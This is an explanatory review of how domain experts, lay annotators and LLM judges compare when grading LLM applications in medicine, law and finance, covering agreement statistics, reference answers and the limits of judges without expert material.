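# Domain experts as annotators in the automated evaluation of LLM applications in law, medicine and finance

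## How automated evaluation works and where expert knowledge enters

An LLM application is a product built on a large language model (LLM) for a particular task, such as answering patients' questions, reviewing contracts or summarising company accounts for an analyst. Its developer needs to know how often the free text it produces is wrong, both before launch and after every change of model or prompt. In law, medicine and finance, recognising errors often requires expert knowledge. Expert review is slow and expensive, so developers now use a second language model, called an LLM judge, to grade most of the outputs.

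Using LLMs as judges is a recent practice. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found seven healthcare studies that used LLM judges in 2024, 81 in 2025 and another 46 in the first two months of 2026. In *SoK*, a survey of methods for grading legal answers, Nagl (2026) observes that legal benchmarks have converged since 2025 on one design, in which an expert writes criteria for each task and an LLM checks answers against them.

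That design still involves an expert. An annotator is anyone who writes criteria or model answers for an evaluation, or grades outputs. A domain expert is an annotator with professional training and practice in the field, such as a physician, a lawyer or a financial analyst. Automation replaces most of the grading by domain experts, but they still do several other jobs, which are easiest to see by following a single answer.

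### One answer, from question to release

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) illustrates the smallest unit of automated grading with a medical exchange. A patient reports that daily ACE inhibitors, a common first treatment for high blood pressure, have not helped and that their blood pressure still averages 145/95. The application replies that a common next step is a low-dose thiazide diuretic, such as hydrochlorothiazide 12.5 mg. The judge receives the conversation, the reply and one criterion, and returns pass or fail. The criterion requires the reply to name a standard second-line drug class and a correct starting dose.

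Anyone can see whether a reply names a drug and a dose, but judging whether they are the right ones requires medical knowledge. That knowledge has to come from the person who wrote the criterion, a guideline supplied to the judge model, or the model's training.

A full evaluation combines thousands of such verdicts, with human decisions before and after them. *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care* (Jha, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes one from start to finish, for a chatbot that answers questions from pregnant women in India.

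Expert knowledge first enters in the choice of test questions. The team had 781 real questions that users of an existing WhatsApp service had typed in English, Hindi and Assamese. Real questions include few emergencies, and the chatbot referred only four of the 781 straight to emergency care, so these questions alone could not show how reliably it catches urgent cases. The medical partners therefore wrote 150 patient profiles and set the correct response to each: emergency care now, care the same day, or an ordinary answer. This required clinical knowledge because the same symptom can call for different responses. A severe headache with disturbed vision needs emergency care during pregnancy, when it may signal pre-eclampsia (a dangerous blood-pressure disorder), but same-day care after the birth. On questions generated from these profiles, the chatbot caught 78 of 90 urgent cases.

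The next step is to set the standard for a good answer, which can be a reference answer or a rubric. A reference answer is a sample solution with which the judge compares the output. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), the reference is a physician's own reply, and full marks require the same core advice, warning signs and degree of urgency. A rubric is a list of criteria, often with points. The medical benchmark HealthBench has 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians, according to *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026). The Chinese benchmark in that paper attaches 30 yes-or-no criteria to each of 2,500 cases. Jha's team went through three versions of its criteria because the experts kept commenting on faults that the original four headings didn't cover.

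Gemini Pro, acting as the judge, graded the chatbot's answers on 14 criteria, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst). Early versions of the judge agreed with the experts only 68.3% of the time. These versions marked down "I don't know", rewarded fluent but unsupported claims, and flagged India-specific guidelines as errors. A developer looking only at the scores would have concluded that the chatbot had a correctness problem. Expert labels, which are domain experts' own verdicts on individual outputs, revealed the judge's errors. The team then gave the judge the relevant guideline passages and instructed it to check whether they supported each claim, which brought its grades much closer to the experts' judgments.

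Averaging the grades over all 781 questions gives an aggregate score for each version of the chatbot, where lower is better. The version with both guideline search and emergency triage scored best of the four on correctness (1.39, against 1.46 to 1.57) and worst on completeness (1.74, against 1.63 for the version with neither). Averages cannot determine whether correctness or completeness matters more to a pregnant woman with a vague pain. The medical partners preferred a chatbot that sometimes refuses a valid question to one that answers a dangerous question badly.

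Before release, three maternal-health professionals graded 59 free-text answers. Two of the answers had serious errors of correctness and none had a serious safety problem, although with only 59 answers the true rate of serious safety problems could still be about 6%. The experts' grades were also used to check the judge. On correctness, the judge's agreement with the experts was .31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while the experts' agreement with each other was .45. Jha and colleagues therefore relied on the judge to compare versions and on the experts for the final assessment of safety. Their partners went ahead with a small pilot.

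Choosing the questions, writing the criteria, labelling outputs and checking the judge therefore all required someone who knew medicine, and the decision to release drew on all four tasks.

### Why developers gave up counting words

For years, the usual way to compare an output with a reference answer was a cheaper one, scoring how similar the two texts are. ROUGE measures how many words and word sequences they share, while BERTScore compares numerical representations of what the words mean. Neither checks whether the text is true. If the blood-pressure reply said 125 mg instead of 12.5 mg, the dose would be ten times too high, but the overlap would hardly change because only one item in the sentence differs. Law adds the opposite problem. Nagl points out that a defensible solution loses marks if it takes a different path from the reference answer and so uses different words.

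The standard evidence comes from *Legal Case Document Summarization* (Shukla, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2022), in which three legal experts scored machine-written summaries of Indian court judgments. The study correlated their scores with automatic ones. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no relation. The three variants of ROUGE reached .21, .21 and .13, and BERTScore reached .07. The experts' scores correlated with one another at .53, so the experts shared some judgment that the automatic scores could have matched.

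The study was small, covering five judgments and seven summarisation systems, and other evidence conflicts with it. *A Comparative Study of Quality Evaluation Methods for Text Summarization* (2024) also looked at legal documents and found correlations of .6 to .8 between human ratings and two of the ROUGE variants, though they were not statistically significant. The correlations for the third variant and BERTScore were only .2 to .4. The two studies' results alone are not enough to reject word overlap as a measure of quality. The dose example is a better argument against it, because the problem it shows would remain however large the sample.

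An LLM judge does not automatically match expert ratings better than ROUGE does. In one study of Swiss court decisions that Nagl lists, the judge and ROUGE each correlated .26 with expert ratings. *LiveMedBench* (2026) reports the same figure for agreement between physicians and a judge without a rubric. On summaries of Indian consumer cases, *Nyay-Darpan* (2025) found that the judge's correlation with human ratings ranged from .43 to .86 and tended to be lower on questions that required more legal knowledge. It was highest on whether a summary had the right business sector and lowest on whether it had the legal issues right.

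### Who the annotators are

The people who carry out "human evaluation" differ widely in expertise. A crowd worker does small paid tasks through an online platform and has no training in the field, but can judge whether the blood-pressure reply is readable, polite and relevant to the question. A student or recent graduate knows the vocabulary and can follow a reference answer, but has little or no experience of practice. A generalist professional is qualified and practising, and would recognise 12.5 mg as an ordinary starting dose. A specialist works in the exact area of the question. In one *ClinConsensus* case, about suspected lung inflammation caused by a cancer immunotherapy, all eleven models tested omitted the same specialised diagnostic steps. A general practitioner grading without a rubric might well have missed the omission.

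Studies do not always distinguish these grades of expertise when they call someone an "expert". The three legal experts in the study by Shukla and colleagues were two recent law graduates and one senior law teacher. *Summarisation of German Judgments in conjunction with a Class-based Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes more precisely between reviewers who had passed only the first state examination, which ends university study, and the two who had also passed the second and were fully qualified lawyers. In ClinConsensus, one group of 90 physician graders consisted of 80 residents (doctors still in specialist training) and 10 attending physicians, while a second group of 45 had no residents.

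Where an expert's knowledge comes from matters as well as their rank. The judge that flagged Indian guidelines as errors had plenty of medical knowledge, but from outside India. A physician trained in another health system might have made the same mistake, and a lawyer is an expert only in some jurisdictions.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose that a domain expert and an LLM judge both grade 1,000 answers from a medical application as acceptable or unacceptable, with these results:

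| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert accepts** | 825 | 75 | 900 |
| **Expert rejects** | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Raw agreement is the share of items on which the two graders give the same verdict, here 825 plus 25 out of 1,000, or 85%. Much of this agreement could be chance, because most of the answers are good and two graders who each accept 90% of answers will often agree even without reading them.

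Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement that chance alone would produce,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here each grader accepts 90% of the answers and rejects 10%, so by chance they would both accept 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both reject 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance agreement, pₑ, is therefore 0.82, and kappa is (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, which is about a sixth of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

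A judge's sensitivity is the share of acceptable answers that it accepts, here 825 of 900, or 92%. Its specificity is the share of unacceptable answers that it rejects, here 25 of 100, or 25%. The judge therefore accepts three out of four unacceptable answers. This is the error that matters most in a medical application, and the 85% agreement rate does not show it.

Macro-F1 is calculated from the same table. For each label, F1 is twice the number of items to which both graders gave that label, divided by the total number of times the two graders used it. This is 1,650 / 1,800, or .92, for "acceptable" and 50 / 200, or .25, for "unacceptable". Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the two, .58. Zheng and colleagues use it because the rare label counts as much as the common one.

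A useful comparison is a judge that accepts everything without looking:

| | Judge in the example | Judge that accepts everything |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 85% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | .17 | 0 |
| Sensitivity | 92% | 100% |
| Specificity | 25% | 0% |
| Macro-F1 | .58 | .47 |

On raw agreement the rubber stamp wins.

A weakness of kappa is that "chance" agreement can be defined in several ways. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists three common definitions, the simplest of which treats both graders as if they were tossing a fair coin. Under that definition pₑ is 0.5, and the 1,000 answers in the table above yield .70 instead of .17. Gwet's AC1, a further variant, assumes less chance agreement the more lopsided the verdicts are, and gives .82 for the same answers. A kappa-type figure therefore means little unless the study names the version and reports how common bad answers were,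 and printing the whole table is safer.

Raw agreement also exceeds kappa in real evaluations. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a benchmark of general chatbot answers, and found that every judge's raw agreement with humans exceeded its kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points. The best judge had 85% raw agreement and a kappa of .51. Some of this gap probably comes from ties, because the raw figure excludes comparisons that humans called a draw. On RewardBench, where every pair of answers has a designated winner, the average gap was only about 10 points. In healthcare, Li and colleagues found a median raw agreement of .83 across 13 studies and a median kappa of .78 across 10, but the two medians are not directly comparable because they come from largely different studies. One study that reported both measures found raw agreement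 of .80 and a kappa of .59.

Many evaluations use points instead of verdicts, and these need other statistics. Correlation measures whether the answers that one grader scores higher also get higher scores from the other. It doesn't measure whether the two graders' scores are at the same level. Nagl notes that a judge could give every answer three points too many and still have a correlation of 1. This error wouldn't affect a ranking of applications, but it could invalidate a pass mark.

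The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the items themselves and not from who graded them. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide, and the ICC was .58 for a single professor and .96 for the mean of all 17. The second figure follows from the first, because if one grader has reliability r, the mean of k graders has reliability k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r). So an automated judge's "agreement with experts" means something different when it is measured against one expert than when it is measured against the average of a panel.

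### Repeatable is not the same as right

All of these statistics compare one grader with another, or with itself on a second run. A score is reliable if it changes little with the grader, the run or the day, and valid if it measures what people use it to measure. The judge that accepts everything is perfectly reliable because its scores never change, but they don't measure whether an answer is good.

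An LLM judge can be highly consistent and still biased. Norman and colleagues showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge would pick the answer shown first half the time. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, deviated from that rate by 19 percentage points, yet its repeat-run reliability was at least .95. A developer who tested only for consistency would have ranked it among the best judges available.

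An evaluation can also lack validity when the judge makes no mistakes, because the criteria reward the wrong thing. Across the eleven models in ClinConsensus, answers met 60% of the generic criteria, such as clear communication and proper disclaimers, but only 39% of the criteria specific to the patient's case. A score that averages both kinds therefore partly measures generic qualities rather than how well the answer handles the case. Human graders can also reward the wrong things. Nagl cites studies in which marks rose with the length of an answer and the legibility of the handwriting.

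A judge's grades can be valid for one purpose but not for another. Jha's team trusted theirs to show which of two chatbots was better, but not whether either was safe.

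## What annotators without domain training miss

Crowd workers and other lay annotators provide the cheapest human grades, and they can judge well enough whether an answer is readable, polite and relevant. But the most serious faults in medical, legal and financial answers often don't affect any of these qualities.

Medicine has the clearest examples. The physicians' grading guide in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) includes examples of a chatbot recommending antibiotics for a viral illness and of one advising a parent about a child's fever without mentioning that a baby under three months with a temperature above 38°C needs emergency care. A careful layperson could look up whether antibiotics treat viral illnesses, but the fever advice contains nothing false to look up. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) points out that a false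 claim can contradict something the reader knows or finds elsewhere, whereas an omission gives no signal.

In law, an answer can look correct but be out of date. In 2022, South Korea replaced its national fire safety code with two new codes. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom et al., 2026) reports that search engines often still rank pages with the old code highest, because years of clicks have made them popular, and that language models trained on older text repeat the obsolete standards. An answer based on the old code cites a provision that really existed, so only an annotator who knows about the reform will recognize that it is outdated.

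In finance, a wrong method can produce the right number. *FinQA* (2021), a set of questions about company reports, includes one on the percentage change in the total fair value of a company's unvested shares. The model under test calculated the percentage change in the number of shares instead. The average value per share was 42 in both years, so the answer was the same. An annotator who looked only at the final figure would approve a method that gives the wrong answer whenever the value per share changes.

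Annotators who can't tell a right dose from a wrong one can only distinguish the two answers by other features, such as tone. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites a finding by Hosking and colleagues that an answer's assertiveness can skew how many factual errors people perceive in it. A developer who checks an LLM judge against such labels is partly testing whether the judge shares the annotators' tastes.

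### Lay readers and medical answers

The best-known experiment on this is dated because it used GPT-3. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 patient questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians then voted yes, maybe or no on whether each AI answer was accurate. Their combined votes rated 56% of the answers as high accuracy and 44% as low.

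The team recruited 300 lay participants for three experiments of 100 people each, using 30 doctors' answers, 30 high-accuracy AI answers and 30 low-accuracy ones. In one experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer, and they were right about half the time. In another, 96 participants rated ten answers each without knowing the source:

| Lay participants' ratings | Doctors' answers | AI answers, high accuracy | AI answers, low accuracy |
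|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Easy for them to understand (1–5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

If the participants are treated as judges of the AI answers and the physicians' labels as the standard, their sensitivity is 95% and their specificity 13%, close to those of a judge that accepts every answer. The participants rated the accurate AI answers slightly higher than the inaccurate ones on every measure, so they could detect some difference in quality. They also rated the doctors' answers lowest on every measure.

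The three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words, so length doesn't explain these ratings. Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in length, sentiment or a standard readability score, but participants found the AI answers easier to understand. The examples suggest why. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explained that the usual cause is a collapsed lung, and described the drain that treats it. GPT-3 said that the surgery might help but that this was "not guaranteed". GPT-3's reply is shorter and smoother, and a reader without medical training has no reason to prefer the doctor's.

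The gap between physicians and laypeople is probably smaller than these figures suggest. "Low accuracy" was a loose label, since an answer could receive it with three votes of "maybe" and one of "yes". The physicians who assigned it also knew that a machine had written the answers. In a follow-up, physicians who knew the source rated AI answers well below doctors' answers, while six others who didn't know the source rated the two about equally. Differences between the two groups of graders could also explain this result, but some of the 44% may reflect prejudice against machines.

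*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study with newer models, avoided that problem by hiding the source of the answers from everyone. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from a medical forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models and ranked ChatGPT first on accuracy, completeness and urgency. The laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. Laypeople found ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians considered them more accurate and complete, but their trust in Gemini's answers rose with accuracy.

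The two groups answered different questions, since the laypeople rated trust, clarity and usefulness but not accuracy. The physicians flagged almost no invented facts, so the differences they found between the models were mostly less obvious, such as what an answer left out or how urgent it made the problem sound. With 15 raters the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that lay ratings become less informative as models stop making obvious mistakes.

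### More annotators, the same bias

A common remedy for unreliable annotators is to hire more of them and average their scores, which reduces random errors but not a bias they all share. Suppose each annotator's score is the correct score plus a shared bias b and an independent random error with standard deviation s. The average of k annotators' scores then has a random error with standard deviation s/√k, but its bias is still b. With s = 1 point and b = 0.5 points, going from one annotator to 25 cuts the standard deviation from 1 point to 0.2 but leaves the bias at 0.5.

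Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, found such a bias. Three communication experts, a varying number of crowd workers and three LLMs rated 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The raters scored the replies on 21 components, such as whether the supporter validated the other person's emotions. The study measured agreement with weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for rating scales that penalises small disagreements less than large ones.

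The experts' median agreement with one another was .58. Crowd workers' agreement with the experts ranged from .1 to .63, with a median of .33. (The paper's discussion gives the median as .20, but its detailed results support .33.) The three LLMs performed similarly to one another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the one the study compared with the experts in detail, reached a median of .60, about the same as the experts among themselves. The crowd gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 components.

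The crowd's errors affected particular replies, which made them more harmful than a uniform inflation that a developer could subtract. Among the conversations in one dataset that the experts considered dismissive, 48% had at least one crowd worker who thought the same response validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in that way. One supporter had written "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive. One of four crowd workers agreed, while the other three thought the remark validated the person's emotions, showed understanding or encouraged them to say more.

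Averaging the judgments of several crowd workers did not bring agreement up to the experts' level. Workers on another of the datasets had received an hour of training, but their agreement also fell short of the experts' level.

Yet the same study contains a good argument against relying on experts. For some conversations, the people who had asked for support rated how understood or cared for the reply made them feel. The crowd matched these ratings better than the experts did on six of the nine components that had them, with a median kappa of .33 against .11. Kumar and colleagues suspect that politeness inflated both the crowd's and the recipients' ratings and made them look alike. Even so, a communication scholar may be the wrong person to judge how a reply feels to its recipient, though better placed to judge whether it follows the principles of good support.

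### Older comparisons in finance and law

Direct comparisons in the other two fields are fewer and older. For *FinQA*, two finance professionals and a group of crowd workers each answered a sample of 200 questions that required calculations from company reports. Both groups were paid $2 a question, but the professionals got 91% right and the crowd workers 51%. The two professionals agreed with each other on 93% of answers, while pairs of crowd workers agreed on about 60%. *ConvFinQA* (2022), a follow-up with conversational questions, found nearly the same gap, with professionals at 89% and crowd workers at 47%.

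These people were answering questions, whereas grading is often easier because the grader has a worked solution to follow. Without one, a grader who couldn't have found the answer has little besides its presentation to judge it by. The best specialised model in the 2021 study scored 61%, so even then a developer using crowd workers would have had its model graded by people who were worse at the task than the model.

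The legal comparison is more than a decade old and less one-sided. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues gave privacy experts, graduate students of law and public policy, and crowd workers the same website privacy policies and asked nine questions about what the companies did with personal data. All three groups interpreted certain data collection and deletion practices similarly. They disagreed most about whether and how a company shared data, which is arguably what a user most needs to know.

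The experts also disagreed among themselves, which Reidenberg and colleagues attributed to the policies' ambiguous wording. So a lay reader who disagreed with an expert was not always wrong. In an evaluation, crowd labels may therefore be adequate for plainly worded clauses, but even a single expert's label is uncertain when the clause is ambiguous.

### Qualified readers also miss errors

A medical degree does not solve the problem. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) tested this on 541 chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. The first readers were a mix of medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole, then marked factual errors section by section. GPT-5 searched for errors separately. Medical experts and professional fact-checkers then reviewed the sections on which the readers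 disagreed with one another or with the model.

When a first reader marked an error, the medical experts usually confirmed it. But each reader found only about 20% of the errors in the final set, and the share was low in all three groups, including medical professionals. An error in a long answer is often a single phrase in an otherwise correct paragraph, and a reader has to question that phrase to find it.

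Ratings of whole answers revealed even fewer errors. Most of the longer answers that readers gave the top rating for accuracy contained at least one section with an error. "Fully accurate" was also the most common rating for short answers in which every section had an error.

The figure of 20% depends on the reviewers. They saw the comments of whoever had flagged an error and could have been swayed by a persuasive but mistaken one. They also saw mostly disputed sections, so the final set can't include errors that nobody suspected. Still, incomplete labels made the LLM judge look much worse. When Cecil and Freedman kept only the sections on which all first readers agreed, six sections in the whole collection contained an error, and only 2% of the judge's flags were correct. After the experts' review, 90% were correct. That figure is somewhat inflated because the review drew partly on the judge's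 own flags, but a developer with only the first labels would have rejected a useful judge.

An annotator's depth of training also affects what they look for. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), which deals with scholarly questions, annotators who knew the literature well appeared to have more specific expectations of how fully an answer should support its claims. The LLM judge agreed more closely with annotators whose knowledge was more general.

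In published health research, laypeople seldom do the grading alone. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 studies in which people graded LLM answers on health:

| Who graded the answers | Studies |
|---|---|
| Clinicians from a single specialty | 51 |
| Clinicians from several specialties | 5 |
| Clinicians together with patients, students or other non-clinicians | 9 |
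| Non-clinicians only | 3 |
| Not clearly reported | 3 |

Twenty of the 51 single-specialty panels had only one or two members. The scoring criteria are a bigger weakness than the small panels. Of the 71 studies, 45 assessed factual correctness, but only 12 had an explicit criterion for potential harm, four for whether the information was up to date, and one for whether the answer gave appropriate warnings. A physician may notice a missing warning without being asked to look for one, but the score sheet may have nowhere to record it.

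Yang and colleagues also found the opposite mismatch, in which clinicians rated how understandable or empathetic patients would find an answer. Their review left out studies whose main purpose was to develop or optimise a model, so it doesn't cover the people developers hire for their own tests.

### Grading law without lawyers

The evidence so far comes from people who worked mostly from what they already knew. In *FinanceMath* (2023), reference material narrowed the gap between experts and non-experts from 15 points to 8. Two holders of the CFA, a professional qualification for financial analysts, and two non-experts each solved 50 problems. Without books or internet, the experts averaged 73% and the non-experts 58%. Both pairs then used textbooks and the internet to correct their mistakes, which raised the experts to 92% and the non-experts to 84%. The non-experts with reference material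 therefore did better than the experts without it. However, if the participants knew which answers were wrong, they had help that a grader doesn't get.

The benchmark by Chae and colleagues contains 876 real questions about Korean fire-safety rules, with the official answers that the National Fire Agency gave on a public petition website. Two of the researchers, who say they have no specialised legal expertise, independently graded GPT-4o's answers as correct or incorrect. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was .88, far above the .45 that Jha's maternal-health experts reached on correctness, although the two tasks differ too much for a fair comparison.

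One of the questions shows how this was possible. The questioner wants to know whether an open-air corridor along one side of a building counts towards the "floor area" used to decide whether a storey is windowless. A windowless storey must have extensive equipment, such as sprinklers. The fire-safety decree sets the test but leaves the definition of floor area to a decree under the Building Act, which measures to the centrelines of walls and columns.

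A layperson grading from memory would have to know that the second decree exists and governs the question. The two researchers had the legal texts and the agency's answer, which named the provision and stated the conclusion, so they only had to decide whether GPT-4o had reached the same result. The official answer can also reveal omissions. The human graders marked GPT-4o down when it gave a generic reply that left out a body it should have named, such as the Ministry of National Defense, but the LLM judge often let such replies pass.

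Legal expertise was still necessary, but fire officers had already supplied it by identifying the governing provisions, interpreting them and writing down the result. Comparing an answer with theirs then took careful reading more than legal training. This is a strong case against paying lawyers to grade every output for questions with a settled official answer.

The kappa of .88 measures agreement between two members of one research team, who could share the same misunderstandings, so it doesn't establish that the grades were right. The study reports no comparison with lawyers. In 10.8% of cases the human graders accepted an answer that the LLM judge had rejected, often because the answer gave more detail than a terse official reply. The researchers treated these rejections as errors by an overly strict judge. They may well be right, but someone without legal training can verify the extra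 detail only where the supplied texts cover it.

The method also depends on the official answer staying correct. The collection of legal texts reflects the law on 30 April 2025. If an amendment changes a rule, graders who rely on the old material will mark the new, correct answer wrong, and their kappa could still be .88.

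## How LLM judges fail without expert material

The two researchers who graded fire-safety answers had no legal training, but they could compare the answers with the official ones. Many LLM judges are given only the question, the output, and general criteria such as correctness, clarity and helpfulness. Anything else needed for a verdict has to come from the judge model's training.

### Grading a question means answering it

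*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 160 business and finance questions, one of which shows why this is a problem. Abigail leases telephones for two years from 1 April 2023, paying $3,000 at the start and $9,000 at the end of March in each of the next two years. The question asks how the lease affects her accounts for 2023. For low-value items, the international accounting standard for leases allows her to spread the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, which gives $10,500 a year and $7,875 for the nine months of 2023. She has paid only $3,000 of this, so the accounts must also show $4,875 as owed.

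Suppose an application gives the expense as $3,000, the amount paid, and a judge has to grade that answer without a reference. The judge must first work out the correct figure and then compare the two. If it correctly gets $7,875, it will reject the answer. If it makes the same mistake as the application, it will accept the wrong answer, and it would also reject a correct one. A reference answer supplies the correct figure, so the judge only has to compare the two figures.

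Krumdick and colleagues tested this with models from 2024. Six models answered the finance questions and 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from MT-Bench, and each of the 1,200 answers received three human grades. The finance professionals who had written the finance questions also graded the answers to them. Five of the models then acted as judges. Each judge had also answered the questions itself, so the study could separate the questions it had got right from those it had got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between judge and annotators:

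| Judge | Questions it got right: no reference | Same, with expert reference | Questions it got wrong: no reference | Same, with expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | .46 | .59 | .16 | .81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | .61 | .73 | .13 | .69 |
| Phi-4 | .48 | .67 | .03 | .56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | .31 | .54 | .08 | .56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | .23 | .43 | .18 | .65 |

Without a reference, judges agreed with the annotators little better than chance on questions the judges themselves had answered incorrectly. An expert's reference raised agreement on these questions to between .56 and .81. Over all questions, even the small Qwen model with a reference agreed with the annotators better than GPT-4o did without one.

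The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable, because kappa depends on how common good answers are, and hard questions have fewer of them. A second experiment avoids this problem by having the judges choose between one correct and one incorrect answer to the same question. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa was .78 on questions it had got right and .30 on the others. When it wrote its own reference answer first, kappa rose to .86 on the questions it had got right and fell to .16 on the others. Writing a reference answer first didn't help any of the five judges choose better on questions they couldn't answer correctly.

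The study probably overstates the value of the expert references somewhat. The annotators saw the same references as the LLM judges and had instructions to treat them as correct, so an error in a reference could lead both to the same wrong grade. The analysts had checked the finance references repeatedly, which limits the number of such shared mistakes, but some of the rise in agreement may not reflect a gain in accuracy.

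A reference answer has to be correct, but an expert doesn't have to write it. Krumdick and colleagues compared several kinds of reference on the questions GPT-4o could answer. Across the five judges, kappa was .46 with no reference, .61 with a GPT-4o answer that people confirmed, and .69 with an answer written by a person. It fell to .21 with references that people altered to make them wrong. Using unchecked model answers as references is therefore risky. Of the 40 reference answers GPT-4 wrote for the MT-Bench questions, 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

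### Shared blind spots

When a developer uses the same model for the application and the judge, the judge also can't answer the questions that the application gets wrong, apart from random variation between runs. GPT-4o got 68% of the finance questions right, so a GPT-4o judge without references would be least reliable on the other 32%, which contain all the errors it is supposed to find.

Adding a judge from another developer helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared newer LLM judges with existing labels on nine datasets, including HealthBench. On all seven that used rating scales, the judges agreed with one another more than with the labels. Shared blind spots could explain this, but so could noisy labels, because random labeling mistakes lower the judges' agreement with the labels but not with one another. Either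 way, unanimity among LLM judges is weak evidence that their verdict is right.

The link between answering and judging doesn't seem limited to finance. Nagl cites another benchmark on which models that solved more of the problems also judged the solutions more accurately. Judges should therefore improve as models do, and current models can answer many questions that GPT-4o couldn't. But the applications improve too, and their remaining errors are on harder questions, where the judge is also more likely to fail. The judge's overall agreement with experts could rise from one year to the next without the judge getting any better at catching the errors that remain.

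### Reasoning for longer

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found little sign that a model can make up for missing expert material by reasoning at greater length. They asked six models to classify 1,000 texts from finance, law and biomedicine that experts had already labelled, and gave the models the written guidelines for the labels. The evidence is indirect because the models did not grade an application's answers, but a judge needs much the same knowledge.

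Four of the models without built-in reasoning (Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) had average accuracies between 64.2% and 68.7%. Accuracy varied much more between tasks than between models. All four reached at least 83% on a dataset of contract clauses, but none exceeded 47% on one about the function of passages in court decisions. Telling the models to think step by step lowered each average by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points.

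The other two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, were reasoning models from early 2025. They did slightly better, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. With 200 texts per dataset, the study could easily have missed a gain of a few points, though not a large one. Discussion among three models helped more, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet limited the gain because it rarely changed its first label, whether right or wrong.

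Tests on newer models support the same conclusion. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, setting the judges to high reasoning effort changed their accuracy by at most half a percentage point. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), whose judges included GLM-5.3 and Claude Haiku 4.5, found that judges classified answers as accurate or not with 96.5% accuracy at default effort and 96.4% at low effort. Reasoning can help a model apply what it has learned, but it can't supply a rule the model never learned or a standard that nobody stated.

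### When there is no single right answer

Much professional advice, unlike the lease question, has no single correct answer, and an LLM judge can be wrong about what makes such advice good. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024) wrote 25 prompts on diet and 25 on mental health and had GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo answer each one. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answer in their own field, both overall and on specific aspects. GPT-4, already an older model at the time, judged the same pairs on the same criteria, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told it to act as an expert in the field.

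| Share of choices on which judge and experts agreed | Dietetics, ordinary prompt | Dietetics, "expert" prompt | Mental health, ordinary prompt | Mental health, "expert" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 64% | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| Accuracy | 56% | 67% | 80% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 60% | 70% | 40% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 80% | 64% | 73% |
| Educational context | 55% | 45% | 60% | 70% |
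| Personalisation | 56% | 44% | 67% | 67% |

These figures are low, since chance alone would produce about 50% agreement. But the experts agreed with one another on only 75% of overall choices in dietetics and 72% in mental health. The judge with the "expert" prompt was seven or eight points below them. That prompt raised agreement by four points in each field, or one question in 25. The figures for single aspects are even less certain because each is based on about ten questions. The fall in agreement on clarity in mental health, from 70% to 40%, could come from different results on just three questions.

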